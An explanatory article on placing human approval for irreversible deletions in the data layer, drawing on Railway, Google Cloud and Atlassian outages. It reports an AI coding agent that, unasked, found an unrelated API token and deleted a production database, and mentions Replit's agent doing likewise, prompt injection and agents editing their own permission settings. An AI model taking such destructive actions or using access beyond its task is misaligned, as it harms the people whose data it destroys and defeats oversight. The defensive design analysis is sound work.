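# Enforcing human approval for irreversible actions in the data model instead of the user interface

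## What an approval gate is and where it can sit

An approval gate is a check in a computer system that stops an action until an authorised person has approved it. Organisations use approval gates for actions where a mistake could have serious consequences, such as paying a supplier, deleting an account or publishing a page. Most people know them as an "Are you sure?" dialog box or a request waiting in a manager's queue. A dialog box only covers the screen it appears on, and most systems offer several ways to start the same action, so a program that starts it another way bypasses the dialog. If the check is instead placed where the system stores or changes the data, the action cannot complete without a recorded approval from a person, however it was started.

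### The parts of the system

A company might keep its customers' names, orders and invoices in a database, a program that stores organised data and reads or changes it on request. The database groups changes into transactions and applies either all the changes in a transaction or none of them. It can discard a transaction's changes until the transaction commits, but not afterwards.

People and programs reach this database through several entry points. Support staff use an admin screen. Other companies' software uses the API (application programming interface), a set of requests that one program can send to another. Every night, a background job removes closed accounts. Background jobs run on a timer or from a queue, with no user present. Engineers write scripts, short programs for a single chore, when something needs repair. Each must present a credential, which is a password, key or token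 that the receiving system accepts as proof of permission.

The newest entry point is the agent, a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it a list of tools, and the model replies with a structured request, or tool call, such as "delete_customer, number 4817". The harness runs the call and returns the result to the model. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that four parties to such a call may all be different: whoever chose the action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credential, and the service that receives the request. The service may receive a valid credential but no information about who wanted the deletion. They also cite a study that counted 177,436 agent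 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for a single connection standard, the Model Context Protocol.

An action is irreversible when the system cannot undo its effects by itself. This can happen because the effect has left the system, like a payment that another bank has received, or because the system has destroyed the information it would need to reverse the action, as when it permanently deletes data that has no backup. Design can change which actions are irreversible. For example, if the system waits for a grace period between a deletion request and the permanent deletion, the data can be recovered until the grace period ends.

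Guides for agent builders use reversibility to decide which actions need a gate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has three tiers. Reads and searches run freely, recoverable actions run with a notice to the user, and deleting data, sending money or publishing content must wait for explicit approval. It puts sending an email in the middle tier, which seems wrong because a sent email usually can't be recalled. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) adds a second axis, the damage if the action is wrong. That seems necessary, because a discarded draft may be as unrecoverable as a deleted customer record, but users wouldn't want to approve the loss of every draft.

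### One deletion, six places for a gate

Suppose a support employee types "delete this customer's records" to the company's agent. The company could require approval at six places between that request and the deletion.

An approval gate can be an instruction telling the model to ask a person before it deletes anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products and found that 5 of the 14 production policy layers it classified work this way, including the CLAUDE.md file in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Such an instruction works only if the model follows it, and text the agent reads while working, such as an email containing hidden commands, can override it. This attack is called prompt injection. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) therefore has the model propose actions and code outside the model authorise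 them, with checks that hold even when the model follows injected instructions. Even a model that always obeyed the company's instruction would not prevent unapproved deletions through the admin screen, the nightly job or the engineers' scripts, because none of these contain a model to instruct.

A permission prompt in the harness does not depend on the model's obedience. The harness holds the tool call, shows it to the user and runs it only if the user approves. In an example from Cloudflare's developer documentation, *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a developer requires approval for the tool that files new issues on the code-hosting site GitHub. The software records the pending call with its arguments and pauses before the tool runs. But the requirement applies only to that agent's connection to GitHub, so a script with its own GitHub credential, or somebody else's agent, can file the issue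 without a pause. Even within an agent, a user who approves "run cleanup.py" has approved only a file name, and the script may delete ten thousand rows. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that checks on tool calls may not observe some execution paths, and describe systems that work at a lower level by intercepting the browser's network requests or confining the tool's whole process.

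The employee may also give up on the agent and open the admin screen. A web screen has two parts: the page in the browser, which shows the dialog, and the handler, the server code that receives the click and carries out the deletion. A check in the handler can still be part of the interface, even though it runs on the server, where no customer can alter it. Suppose the handler refuses any deletion that lacks a manager's approval, but the API has a separate handler that calls the same deletion function without checking for approval. An API call can then delete the customer with nobody's approval. The manager's rule is therefore an interface-level confirmation, which is an approval step attached to one route and missing from the others. Railway, a hosting company, had a split of this kind, because it delayed deletions made through its dashboard but not those made through its API.

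The obvious fix is a shared service that checks for approval before carrying out any customer deletion. The screen, the API and the agent's tool all call it. This is a large improvement, and for many companies it may be enough. But it covers only the programs that call it. If the nightly job sends its own delete command to the database, perhaps because someone wrote it before the service existed, it bypasses the check, as does an engineer who deletes a customer from a database console.

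A data-layer gate is an approval gate in the database itself. For example, the database can block the deletion of a customer row unless it already holds an approval record, a stored entry of who approved that exact action and when. The console, the job, the service and the agent all end up sending a command to the same database, so the rule applies to all of them. This gate can be bypassed too. An administrator with enough privileges can turn the rule off, and anyone who can delete the disk underneath the database doesn't need to send it a command. The database also can't control effects elsewhere, such as a refund that the payment company has already sent.

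For those effects, the remaining place for the gate is the component that holds the credential. If only one component has the key to the payment company's API, and it checks for an approval before using the key, then the agent, the job and the scripts cannot make payments themselves. This is credential confinement, and it fails if there is a second copy of the key in an old configuration file. An agent with overly broad access can delete production data. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion of a live database by the coding company Replit's agent, in July 2025, to a configuration that gave a development task write access to production systems.

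### Older principles behind the idea

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed the underlying requirement, complete mediation, as the third of eight design principles: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, so it applies to the nightly job and the repair script. They also told designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. The "always allow" button in current agent products also remembers an earlier result, though it does so to save the user effort rather than to save computing time.

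Their paper describes something close to a data-layer gate. For example, a user might want a file to change only if two people agree. The paper's general solution is a protected subsystem, a set of programs and data in which only those programs can access the data directly and everyone else must go through specified entry points. The glossary also defines "prescript", a term that did not catch on, as a rule that requires human judgment before an access.

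Applying the principle to agents requires care in defining an access. Surapani and colleagues check each tool call and present this as an instance of complete mediation. That is right for the agent's own actions, but a nightly job can access customer records without making a tool call, so checking every tool call doesn't cover every access to those records. Zhou and Zhang note that one agent action may also cause effects in other tools, other agents and outside services, so someone has to trace the action to each boundary where a check could still stop the effect.

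Three years before Saltzer and Schroeder, a panel working for the US Air Force had asked what the checking component itself must be like. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including people who might write hostile programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a reference monitor, which compares every reference by any program to any data, program or device with a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that implements it has to meet three requirements:

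- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Anderson showed how a real system, the HIS 635 computer, failed. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the machine suspended that check while most of the operating system, GCOS III, ran on the program's behalf. GCOS III could not itself serve as the monitor during those periods because, with its supporting software, it ran to 200,000–300,000 instructions, too many to analyze completely. The study's general rule was that any program that runs with the check off becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard.

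An instruction to a model fails all three requirements. A shared service can be small and hard to tamper with, but someone has to read every job and script that can reach the database to know that the system always invokes it. A short rule inside the database needs no such reading, although any script allowed to disable it counts as part of the gate under Anderson's rule. Harness prompts are open to tampering because the agent can often write to the files that configure the harness. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that addresses this problem. Its coding agents may edit the user's project directories without a prompt, but any write elsewhere in the home directory triggers one, since it could change the agent's own permission settings.

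MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws lists a more familiar version of this weakness as *CWE-602*, in which a server relies on the client, the program at the user's end, to enforce a rule that protects the server. In its example, the server accepts two commands, AUTH, which checks a password, and CHANGE-ADDRESS. The official client sends CHANGE-ADDRESS only after AUTH has succeeded, and the server assumes that every client does so. An attacker can remove the AUTH step from the client and send CHANGE-ADDRESS alone. An agent with an API credential can skip an approval step in the same way without ill intent, because it is a client that never had the approval dialog. MITRE advises developers to repeat every client-side check on the server. Where the two sides must trust each other, it advises managing that trust centrally so that programmers don't leave the check out of any code path.

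The approval itself can have this flaw. In Cloudflare's sample code, the Approve button in the browser sends the server the number of the waiting task and the word "admin" as the approver's name, and the server records the name it receives. In the version for several approvers, one caller could supply two names. A finished product would presumably take the name from the login session instead. A reference monitor would not fix this problem, because Anderson assumed that the system had already identified every user.

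### What current agent products do

Most agent products put their gate in the harness. Wang and colleagues found run-time approval, a pause in which the user allows or rejects a specific operation, in 15 of the 21 products they surveyed as of April 2026. Sixteen had configured limits on files, tools or networks, and 14 had written policies. The survey relied on public documentation and counted a product if it shipped at least one such mechanism, so the figures do not measure how many users leave the prompts on. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats the level of autonomy as a harness setting that can be adjusted per task and per tool. In Claude Code, that setting ranges from a prompt for every dangerous action to a mode with no gates.

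The products differ in what triggers an approval prompt. Claude Code in its default mode asks about shell commands and ChatGPT's Actions ask about calls to outside APIs, while OpenAI's Codex asks only when an operation would leave its sandbox, a closed-off area in which it may work freely. One reason to ask less often is that frequent prompts wear down the people who answer them. In every case, the user approves a command, call, plan or file change that the agent is about to make, and none of these approvals attaches to the customer record. The survey also ranks the layers that can enforce a limit on an agent by how hard they are to bypass. The cloud platform's own access rules rank first, and checks in the application rank last because a bug or a successful prompt injection can defeat them. The ranking is about limits, but the same reasoning probably applies to approvals.

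Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, is an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes its harness gate, an "action guard" that every action passes through before the agent carries it out. The developer labels each type of action in advance. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the guard asks the user to approve or refuse. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, so it goes ahead. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a second AI model judges whether the user needs to see it.

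Twelve people tried the system for an hour each. Several wanted approvals for payments, while six thought the prompt before adding an item to a shopping cart was unnecessary. Four wanted a third answer besides yes and no. For the automated benchmark runs, Mozannar and colleagues could configure the guard to approve everything. That is reasonable in an experiment, but it means anyone who controls the configuration can turn off human approval.

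This kind of gate has the most trouble with the middle category. Wang and colleagues object to using one language model to guard another, because the injected text that misled the agent may mislead the judge too. Even without an attacker, the judge has to work out from only a description of the click whether "Remove" will delete a customer or clear a search filter. By the time the request reaches the database, it is a command to delete a particular row.

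## Railway's dashboard delayed deletions and its API did not

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its production database, the live one with its customers' data, with the hosting company Railway. The database's files were on a volume, a virtual disk that keeps its contents when the program using it restarts. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the volume, and the database with it, using one API call.

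### The two accounts of the incident

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume. It searched for a Railway API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token so that a command-line tool could add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway's API one request containing the volume's ID. Nine seconds later, PocketOS had lost its production database and the backups Railway kept for that volume.

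The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Meanwhile people were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

The agent had instructions that should have stopped it. When Crane asked for an explanation, it quoted a rule against running destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asks for them. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. But the rule it quoted covered only git commands, and the deletion was a request to a hosting company's API. Whoever writes such rules has to think of every kind of destructive command in advance.

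Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It matches Crane's account of the token and the call. Railway's API treated the request like one from a command-line tool or a CI pipeline, which automatically tests and deploys code changes. The token had account scope, the widest Railway offers.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab answered that narrower ones existed but that Railway hadn't made it obvious which to pick. Railway's *Public API* documentation does list a token that works in only one environment of one project, and an agent with only a staging token of that kind couldn't have reached production. But Crane seems to be right that a customer couldn't create a token that could only manage domains. Months later, in *Recommended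 way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, dimau asked for a read-only token. The accepted answer was that Railway had none and that users should instruct the agent to ask permission before doing anything destructive, though PocketOS had also relied on instructions.

They also differ about the backups. Crane complained that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab wrote that the API call had only made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps further copies at another site in case of disaster. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy the staff used. So the deletion was reversible, but only by Railway's staff, and more than 30 hours after the call they still couldn't tell Crane whether they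 would manage it.

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim (2026)*, which works from the public reports, finds two places where no technical control protected production: the token's permissions were too broad, and one delete call could remove the backups along with the data. A third gap was that the API deleted volumes without delay, whereas deleting the same volume from Railway's dashboard would have given PocketOS 48 hours to reverse the deletion.

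### Two routes to the same deletion

In March 2025, Railway added a 48-hour waiting period for deleting whole projects, after many customers had asked for deleted projects back (Railway, 2025). It extended the waiting period to volumes in August (Railway, *Changelog #0252*, 2025). Volume deletions had been permanent until then, and those made through the API remained so after the change.

Another customer discovered this eleven days before PocketOS did. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a database that wouldn't start because two volumes were competing for the same location. On 13 April antjanlaban deleted one with the API call `volumeDelete`, and it turned out to hold the production data. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions from the dashboard, and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public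 API* did warn that the call would permanently delete the volume, so the API was working as documented. Railway later closed the gap, explaining that agents don't hesitate before a bad command the way people do. But antjanlaban's report doesn't mention an agent, and a person in a hurry can evidently make the same mistake.

Railway's dashboard uses the company's public API. The API uses a query language called GraphQL, in which a request that changes data is a mutation, and more than one mutation could lead to the deletion of a volume. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, Railway staff told sungkhum that every deletion from the dashboard took the delayed path, while the call made with PocketOS's token used a mutation without the delay. Both paths ran on Railway's servers, but the delay was still an interface-level safeguard because the API also accepted a mutation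 that skipped it.

Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes the dashboard's path step by step:

1. The user's deletion goes into a patch, a set of staged changes that have no effect until the user deploys them.
2. When the user deploys, a handler on the server checks that this user may access the environment. If the patch destroys anything, the user must also be an administrator and, where the account has it set up, pass two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone).
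3. The handler starts a workflow in Temporal, software that records the progress of long-running processes so that they can wait for days and survive a crash.
4. The workflow writes a deletion time, 48 hours ahead, into the volume's database record and emails the administrators.
5. It waits for a cancellation. If one arrives, it clears the deletion time and restores the volume. If none arrives within 48 hours, it starts a second workflow, which destroys the volume on the machine that holds it.

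If the waiting workflow hits an error, it clears the deletion time and reports the failure. This is a sensible default because a volume kept by accident uses only a little storage, and someone can delete it later.

### A default that deletes

An earlier function in the same post has the opposite default. It decides whether a deletion gets the 48-hour wait at all, and it begins with this test:

`if (!delayDeletion || !user || !patchId)`

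The exclamation mark means "not" and the double bar means "or", so the function deletes the volume immediately unless the caller asks for a delay and supplies both the user who requested the deletion and the patch's identifier.

The delayed workflow records who asked for the deletion and uses the patch identifier when it notifies administrators, so it can't run as written without them. Railway also needs a way to clean up volumes directly. But the function treats a caller who forgot to supply this information the same as one who wants an immediate deletion.

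Suppose a Railway engineer writes a nightly job that removes volumes from abandoned accounts and sets the delay flag to true. The job runs with nobody logged in, so it can't pass a user to the function, which then ignores the flag and deletes every volume at once. The function returns normally, so the logs show no error, and a test that only checks whether the volumes end up deleted will pass. Railway would probably not notice the problem until a customer asked for their data back. Callers with no user need the delay more than people using the dashboard do, because nobody is watching when they delete something.

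Abdelwahab doesn't show whether the API's `volumeDelete` ever went through this function, so the default may not have contributed to PocketOS's loss, though it would be a hazard either way.

Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles include "fail-safe defaults", which says that a system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to permit it. Here, that would mean returning an error when the user or the patch identifier is missing, and requiring callers to request immediate deletion explicitly. ScyllaDB, a database company, handles the backups of deleted database clusters roughly this way. The backups are kept for one day if the caller leaves out the retention setting, and the caller has to set it to zero to delete them immediately. NetApp, which makes storage systems, builds the delay into its storage software, which normally moves a deleted volume into a recovery queue for at least 12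 hours. Developers who write a new screen or script on top of that software don't have to remember to request the delay.

### The fix and its side effects

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) announced that volume deletions through the API would now wait 48 hours, as deletions from the dashboard already did. Railway also delayed the deletion of the volume's backups. These delays would almost certainly have saved PocketOS's data, because Crane had noticed the loss and was writing to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

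Abdelwahab wrote that the issue can't happen again, which is fair for this API call, but the same data can be destroyed in other ways. Wiping a volume empties it without deleting it, and Railway's *Backups* documentation still warns that wiping also deletes all the backups. A week after the fix, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported accidentally replacing a production volume in *Production Data Loss*. The reply offered the 48-hour restoration link only if the volume had been deleted, not wiped. An agent with the database's password could also delete every table without deleting the volume. To protect against the loss of a volume, Railway now recommends logical dumps, exported copies of the data that a customer can keep elsewhere.

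The delay also confused people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes trying to remove an old volume after moving a database to another region. The command-line tool reported that it had deleted the volume and the API returned "true", but the volume still appeared in the list. meirelon tried five times before learning that the deletion was already queued, and suggested that the success message mention the 48-hour delay. The dashboard didn't show the volume because it was no longer attached to any service, so meirelon couldn't see or cancel the pending deletion there.

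alfer-svg (2026), in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, went further with the same problem. The attempts included typing the volume's name into a confirmation dialog, and attaching the volume to a throwaway service and then deleting the service. The volume was called "postgres-volume-R-MM", and the same project had a live production volume called "postgres-volume". An agent that concludes a deletion has failed may well escalate in the same way, with more destructive commands each time and a similar name close by. So an accurate status message is part of the safeguard.

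Other customers wanted Railway to remove deleted volumes sooner. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user on the free plan couldn't redeploy a service because the deleted volume still counted against the plan's resources. Another customer, ddsna, reached a limit of ten volumes for the same reason, and found a button to restore a deleted volume but none to confirm the deletion.

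### A delay is not an approval

The fix made the deletion reversible but didn't require anyone to approve it. Railway announced no new check on who was calling, so an agent with the same token could still queue a production volume for deletion without a person's approval. Railway deletes the volume if nobody objects within 48 hours, whereas an approval gate would keep it until someone approved the deletion.

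egartei5, in *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, shows how much this matters. Someone had deleted a database service by accident. egartei5 recreated it, reattached the old volume and got the website running again. The volume was back in production, but its deletion was still due on 12 August, and the reply was that egartei5 should cancel it with a link in an email to the workspace's administrator. If egartei5 hadn't known about the pending deletion, the repaired website would have lost its database a second time.

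Customers who notice the mistake in time may still lose their data. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected (2026)* describes a customer who knew they had deleted the wrong volume and tried to reattach it within the window. The command appeared to work, but Railway freezes a volume during the waiting period, and the customer needed the emailed link to restore it. They lost the data, which came from a development database. The window can also fall over a weekend. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, and a 48-hour window starting then would close on Sunday afternoon. If nobody uses a database at weekends, the window could close before anyone is back at work.

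A grace period also works only for effects that the system can hold back, such as a payment it hasn't sent yet.

Still, a delay catches some mistakes that an approval would miss. antjanlaban believed they were deleting the right volume, so they would presumably have clicked "approve", and they needed time to discover the mistake. *Replication of Agentic Security Events (2026)*, a catalogue of 199 incidents involving AI agents, suggests that unchecked authority and wrong targets are both common. It classifies 27 incidents as unchecked authority, where an agent took a high-impact step that a human process would have confirmed or limited, and 25 as wrong target, where the agent acted on the wrong environment, path, recipient or amount. An approval is the obvious remedy for unchecked authority. It helps with wrong targets only if the approver can see which volume will be deleted and recognises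 it. A delay gives some protection when they don't, so a company with important data would want both.

### Where an API can ask

Crane argued that a destructive operation should require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. One objection is that a pipeline can call an API when no one is available to confirm. According to Abdelwahab, pipelines have relied on the API running a mutation when an authenticated caller requests it.

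This is a good argument against copying the dashboard's dialog into the API. One of Crane's own suggestions, making the caller type the volume's name, would do little, because an agent can send a name as easily as an ID. Having the first call return a code that the caller must send back in a second call would do little more, because an agent trying to finish a task will read the reply and make the second call.

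But the person who confirms doesn't have to be the caller, and doesn't have to answer during the call. A two-step request could work like this:

1. A program calls `volumeDelete`. The server deletes nothing. It stores a pending record with the volume's ID, the token that made the request and the time, and replies immediately that the deletion is waiting for approval.
2. An administrator gets a message that says which volume it is, which services use it and how much data it holds.
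3. The administrator logs in with two-factor authentication and approves or refuses. The server accepts this answer only from such a login and never from an API token.
4. The server deletes the volume only if the record holds an approval. If someone has put the volume back into use since the request, as egartei5 did, the server cancels the request.

The third step matters most. The agent at PocketOS had a token that could do anything in the account, and if that token could also approve deletions, the agent could have approved the deletions it requested.

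Some pipelines do need deletions to take effect immediately. A pipeline might create a database for every proposed code change, run its tests and delete the database again, dozens of times a day. Nobody wants to approve those deletions, and even a delay could stop the pipeline if volumes awaiting deletion count towards a limit, as they did for ddsna. One solution is to let the pipeline mark a volume as temporary when creating it, and to let tokens delete temporary volumes immediately. The server would have to reject attempts to mark an existing volume as temporary. Otherwise, an agent could mark the production database as temporary and then delete it.

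Older scripts may also assume that a volume is gone as soon as the call returns. That assumption is already wrong on Railway, where `volumeDelete` now returns "true" even though the volume will exist for another two days. Returning "pending" would at least let the script detect the delay.

Railway wouldn't have to build much of this from scratch. It already has staged patches, administrator checks and a workflow that waits up to 48 hours for a message from a person. The main change would be to make the workflow drop the request, instead of carrying it out, when no message comes. Railway would also have to move the approval check to the last step, where the server destroys the volume. If the check stayed in the dashboard's handler, a call like the one that deleted PocketOS's database would bypass it again.

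## Deletions started by a timer and by a script

The API call that deleted PocketOS's volume bypassed a delay that Railway had built for its dashboard. Timers and maintenance scripts can bypass safeguards in a similar way, as happened in large outages at Google Cloud in 2024 and Atlassian in 2022. Neither outage involved AI, and no user was at a screen that could have asked for confirmation.

### A blank field at Google Cloud

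UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, was investing more than A$135 billion for about 647,000 members in March 2024. It ran important systems in a private cloud on Google Cloud VMware Engine, a service where Google reserves servers for one customer's virtual machines.

Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the outage to early 2023, when Google's operators set up one of UniSuper's private clouds. The servers had to meet particular capacity requirements, so the operators used an internal tool instead of the normal process. They followed Google's procedures but left one field blank. The system filled it with a default Google didn't know about at the time, a one-year term ending in automatic deletion.

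When the year was up, the system deleted the private cloud. UniSuper got no warning because Google only sent warnings for deletions that customers had requested, and no customer had requested this one. Customers need a warning more when they haven't requested the deletion, because they don't already know about it. Railway's deletion function had a similar flaw, since it skipped the delay whenever the caller supplied no user.

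Nobody at Google or UniSuper decided to delete UniSuper's systems. The closest anyone came was when the operators used the tool, and they were trying to create a private cloud. They would have correctly approved a dialog to confirm its creation. A useful dialog would have included a warning that Google would delete the private cloud in a year, but the dialog's designer would have needed to know about that default.

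The disruption became public on 2 May 2024. According to UniSuper's *Outage update* (2024), members could log in again from midday on 9 May, though balances might not include transactions the fund hadn't yet processed. The website and the app were working by 13 May, and the retirement calculators came back on 15 May. Pension payments and investment trading continued throughout.

During the outage, UniSuper (2024) said in a joint statement with Google that recovery involved hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications. The statement also said the fund had kept duplicates in "two geographies" and the deletion had reached both. According to Google's later report, the deletion covered a smaller area, one private cloud across two zones of a single region. In both accounts the duplicate didn't help, because it belonged to the same private cloud subscription and was deleted with it.

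The backups survived because some were in Google Cloud Storage, a separate service that the deletion didn't affect, and UniSuper had others with a second provider. UniSuper reported in *What we have learned from our systems outage* (2025) that it had lost no member data and had restored everything within 14 days.

Google corrected the behaviour that had scheduled the deletion and retired the internal tool. Customers can now set up such private clouds themselves through the user interface. Google also searched its database and reviewed every VMware Engine private cloud by hand for the same problem. It says in its report that its services still have safeguards such as recoverable deletion, advance notice and human involvement, but UniSuper's private cloud was deleted without advance notice despite them. Google doesn't say whether a customer would now get a warning before a deliberately set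 term ran out.

A safer system would have stopped the virtual machines at the end of the term, kept the data and asked UniSuper what to do. Keeping the servers reserved would have cost Google money, but a pension fund whose systems had just stopped would have answered quickly.

### A list of the wrong identifiers at Atlassian

Atlassian makes Jira, which tracks work, and Confluence, which holds shared documents. It keeps each customer's products in a container called a site. In its review of the outage, Atlassian (2022) describes a clean-up that went wrong. The company had built the functions of an app called Insight into one of its own products and wanted to remove the standalone app from customers' sites.

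One team asked another to delete an app from a set of sites with an existing script, but gave it a list of the sites' identifiers instead of the identifiers of the app on each site. The API that the script called would delete either an app or a site, depending on the identifier it received, and didn't warn the caller which kind of deletion had been requested. On 5 April 2022, the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes.

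Atlassian did have checks, but none of them caught the error in the list:

- Reviewers looked at which part of the API the script called and how, and didn't compare the identifiers with the app.
- Engineers tested the script in staging, where the production identifiers didn't exist, so the test couldn't show that they were wrong.
- A first production run removed the app from 30 sites correctly, because its identifiers came from before the misunderstanding.
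- Monitoring raised no alarm, because the script deleted the sites through a standard workflow.

People had approved the script's code before it ran, but the mistake was in the data that the engineers gave the script. An approver would probably have stopped the run if shown "883 entire sites" with the customers' names and numbers of active users, but probably not if shown only 883 identifiers. The API could also have caught this mistake without an approver by requiring the caller to specify whether to delete an app or a site and rejecting any identifier of the other kind.

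The first customer complained eight minutes after the script started. If the script was deleting sites at a steady pace, more than 500 of the 883 still existed then. But Atlassian didn't connect the complaint with the script until 08:53, almost an hour after the last deletion. The script had also deleted customers' contact details, and the normal support form required a valid site address, so most affected customers couldn't use it to report the problem.

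Atlassian knew how to restore one site but had no automated way to restore hundreds, because each customer's data sat in databases that other customers were still using. Its first method created new sites with new identifiers. This took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch, and would have taken three weeks in total. Its second method reused the old identifiers and took about 12 hours per site. The first customers got their sites back on 8 April and the last on 18 April, after an outage of up to 14 days. Atlassian said that no customer ultimately lost more than five minutes of data, although for 57 customers it had first restored some databases to an earlier point and had to recover the missing data later.

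The review omits a detail that Atlassian's chief technology officer, Sri Viswanath, gave during the outage. iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"* quotes him as writing that the engineers had run the script with "the wrong execution mode" as well as the wrong list. One mode marked data for deletion, so that Atlassian could still recover it, and the other deleted it permanently. Atlassian needs the permanent mode because it sometimes has to erase data for compliance reasons, as Viswanath explained in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Atlassian reveals more on huge outage* (2022). But it could make permanent deletion a separate operation with its own approval, so that one wrong setting in a script couldn't make a mistaken deletion permanent.

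Atlassian immediately blocked bulk deletions of sites. It then promised to make every deletion of customer data a soft delete, which removes the data from use but keeps it for a retention period. Before each such operation, its engineers would test that they could restore the data. They would then try the operation on Atlassian's own sites before extending it to customers in stages. The team in charge of customer records would also allow deletion only after deactivation. In an August update, Atlassian (2022) reported that it had reduced the services able to delete sites to those that need to, such as its customer support systems. In November, Atlassian (2022) announced an upcoming control that would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it, during which the site's administrators could ask for it back.

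Suspension has an advantage over a silent countdown, because users lose access on the first day and complain while the data is still there. Atlassian's customers would still have had an outage with suspension, but probably a short one. The deactivation rule could have prevented the outage if the script could not deactivate the sites itself. Neither measure requires a person to approve the deletion, although Atlassian also promised a "standardized or automated" review of soft deletes.

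### Why the confirmation never appears

An ordinary confirmation depends on a session, the server's record that a browser belongs to a logged-in user. A background job has no session. It usually runs under a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, and it carries out a decision that somebody made earlier and elsewhere. At Google that was a form from the year before, and at Atlassian it was a list from another team. When the job runs, there is no page to show a dialog on and nobody to click it. If the job calls a function that waits for confirmation, it hangs or fails. The easiest fix is to pass a value such as `confirmed = true`, or to call the underlying deletion function directly. Then the service account's credential is enough to delete anything the account can reach, which is often every customer's data, because the job has to work on all of them.

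Moving the rule closer to the data doesn't always help. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a storage service called S3 that keeps files in "buckets". A bucket's owner can attach a policy that controls who may do what with the files, and can also set a Lifecycle rule, a timer that might delete every file older than 90 days. AWS's *Bucket policies for Amazon S3* warns that Lifecycle rules go on deleting files even if the policy forbids every action by everybody. The policy doesn't stop these deletions because it applies to requesters, and the timer doesn't count as a requester.

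Administrators also can't find the timer's deletions in CloudTrail, the AWS service that logs API requests. AWS's *How S3 Lifecycle interacts with other bucket configurations* explains that these deletions go through internal routes, which CloudTrail doesn't capture. A second type of log does record them, but AWS doesn't guarantee that it is complete. AWS doesn't support Lifecycle rules on buckets where a permanent deletion needs a code from a person's device. This is inconvenient for the owner, but it's better than letting a timer delete files without the code.

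### Approving before the job runs

Since nobody can answer a question while the job is running, a person has to decide beforehand and the job has to be able to find that decision. The simplest way is to store the approval with the record and let the job select only approved records. Take the nightly job that removes closed customer accounts. Normally, it might search for accounts that closed more than a year ago and delete whatever it finds. A company could split that work up:

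1. A timed job finds the accounts that closed more than a year ago and marks them as awaiting approval. It can't delete anything.
2. During the day, a manager sees the list with each customer's name and last activity, and approves or refuses the deletions. The system stores an approval record for each one approved.
3. The nightly job selects the accounts that have an approval record and deletes only those.

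The nightly job's service account must not be able to create approval records.

With this arrangement, the end of UniSuper's one-year term would have put its private cloud on a list, where someone would have noticed that a pension fund was using it. The blank field might have led only to an email asking about it. At Atlassian, the approvals would have named the Insight app on each site. A list of site identifiers would have matched none of them, so the script would have deleted nothing. The design is weaker if the approval requests come from the same faulty list, because the approver would then have to notice the word "site" to prevent the deletion.

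A manager would also be unlikely to read hundreds of separate approval requests carefully. They could instead approve a batch from a summary of the type and number of items and anything unusual, such as accounts with recent activity. The approval should cover a fixed list so that nobody can add an account afterwards.

### Checking again at execution

An approval can be out of date by the time the job uses it. Suppose the manager approves a deletion on Monday, the customer reopens the account on Wednesday, and the job runs on Friday. The approval record still exists, but the manager approved deleting a closed account, and the account is now open.

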